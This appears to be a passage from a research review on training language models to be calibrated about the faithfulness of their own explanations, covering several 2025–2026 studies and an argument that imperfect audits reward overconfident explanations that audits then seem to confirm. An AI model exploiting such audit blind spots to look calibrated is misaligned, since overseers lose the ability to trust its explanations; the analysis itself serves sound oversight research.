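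Most current training methods can't teach a model how confident to be in its explanation. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward by Stangel and colleagues in which the model in effect bets on its answer. This reward has the advantage of requiring only a measure of whether the answer was correct, but for the same reason it can't teach confidence in an explanation. *RL-ARC* (2026) comes closer, because the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, but its Brier term still compares confidence in the answer with the answer's correctness.

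*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) proposes a test of the confidence expressed in a model's explanations. Researchers remove sources of evidence about a patient one after another and check whether the explanation is worded less confidently. But the test compares that wording with the model's uncertainty about the prognosis, so an explanation could pass while giving the wrong reasons.

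In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) found that training on answers didn't make explanations more faithful in their experiments. They removed each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected a model's classification. They then trained two models to name that word, blank it out or replace it to change the classification. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit changed the model's classification.

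Training on these constructed explanations raised faithfulness in 15 of 18 comparisons. For the smaller model, the share of faithful explanations on one sentiment task rose from 12% to 30%. Training instead on the correct classifications lowered faithfulness in 12 of the 18 comparisons and never raised it by more than 4 points.

Only 30% to 44% of the constructed explanations used as labels on the sentiment task passed the test themselves, probably because many texts have no single decisive word. The training examples and the test both depend on editing one influential word, so some of the improvement may be practice for the test. Still, Doi and colleagues show that training on imperfect explanation labels can help even when training on perfect answer labels does not.

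Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, produced such labels by experimenting on the model. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. A trained copy of the model then predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training. Without this training, Qwen was exactly right 8.9% of the time and predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint changed the answer in about half.

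With a small change, this task could be used to train confidence in an explanation. Researchers could ask the copy for a probability with each prediction, run the model without the hint, and use the Brier score to compare the probability with the result. No study appears to have done this. Li and colleagues measured how accurate the explanations were, but not whether the copy was less confident in the inaccurate ones.

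Even if this worked, the confidence would apply only to a narrow question. The copy learns about a hint that the experimenters point out, but an overseer worries about influences nobody has thought to name. Because the copy explains the original model, developers would also need to repeat the training whenever they updated that model.

Random audits could supply labels for ordinary explanations, but then confidence would be only as good as the auditors. Suppose they accept every accurate explanation and notice an inaccurate one with probability $s$. The share that they accept is

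$$p+(1-p)(1-s)=1-s(1-p)$$

and this is the confidence that the Brier score rewards. If 60% of explanations are accurate and auditors notice half of the errors, a perfectly trained model will state 80%. If they notice none, it will state 100% every time, and the audits will appear to confirm that it is perfectly calibrated.
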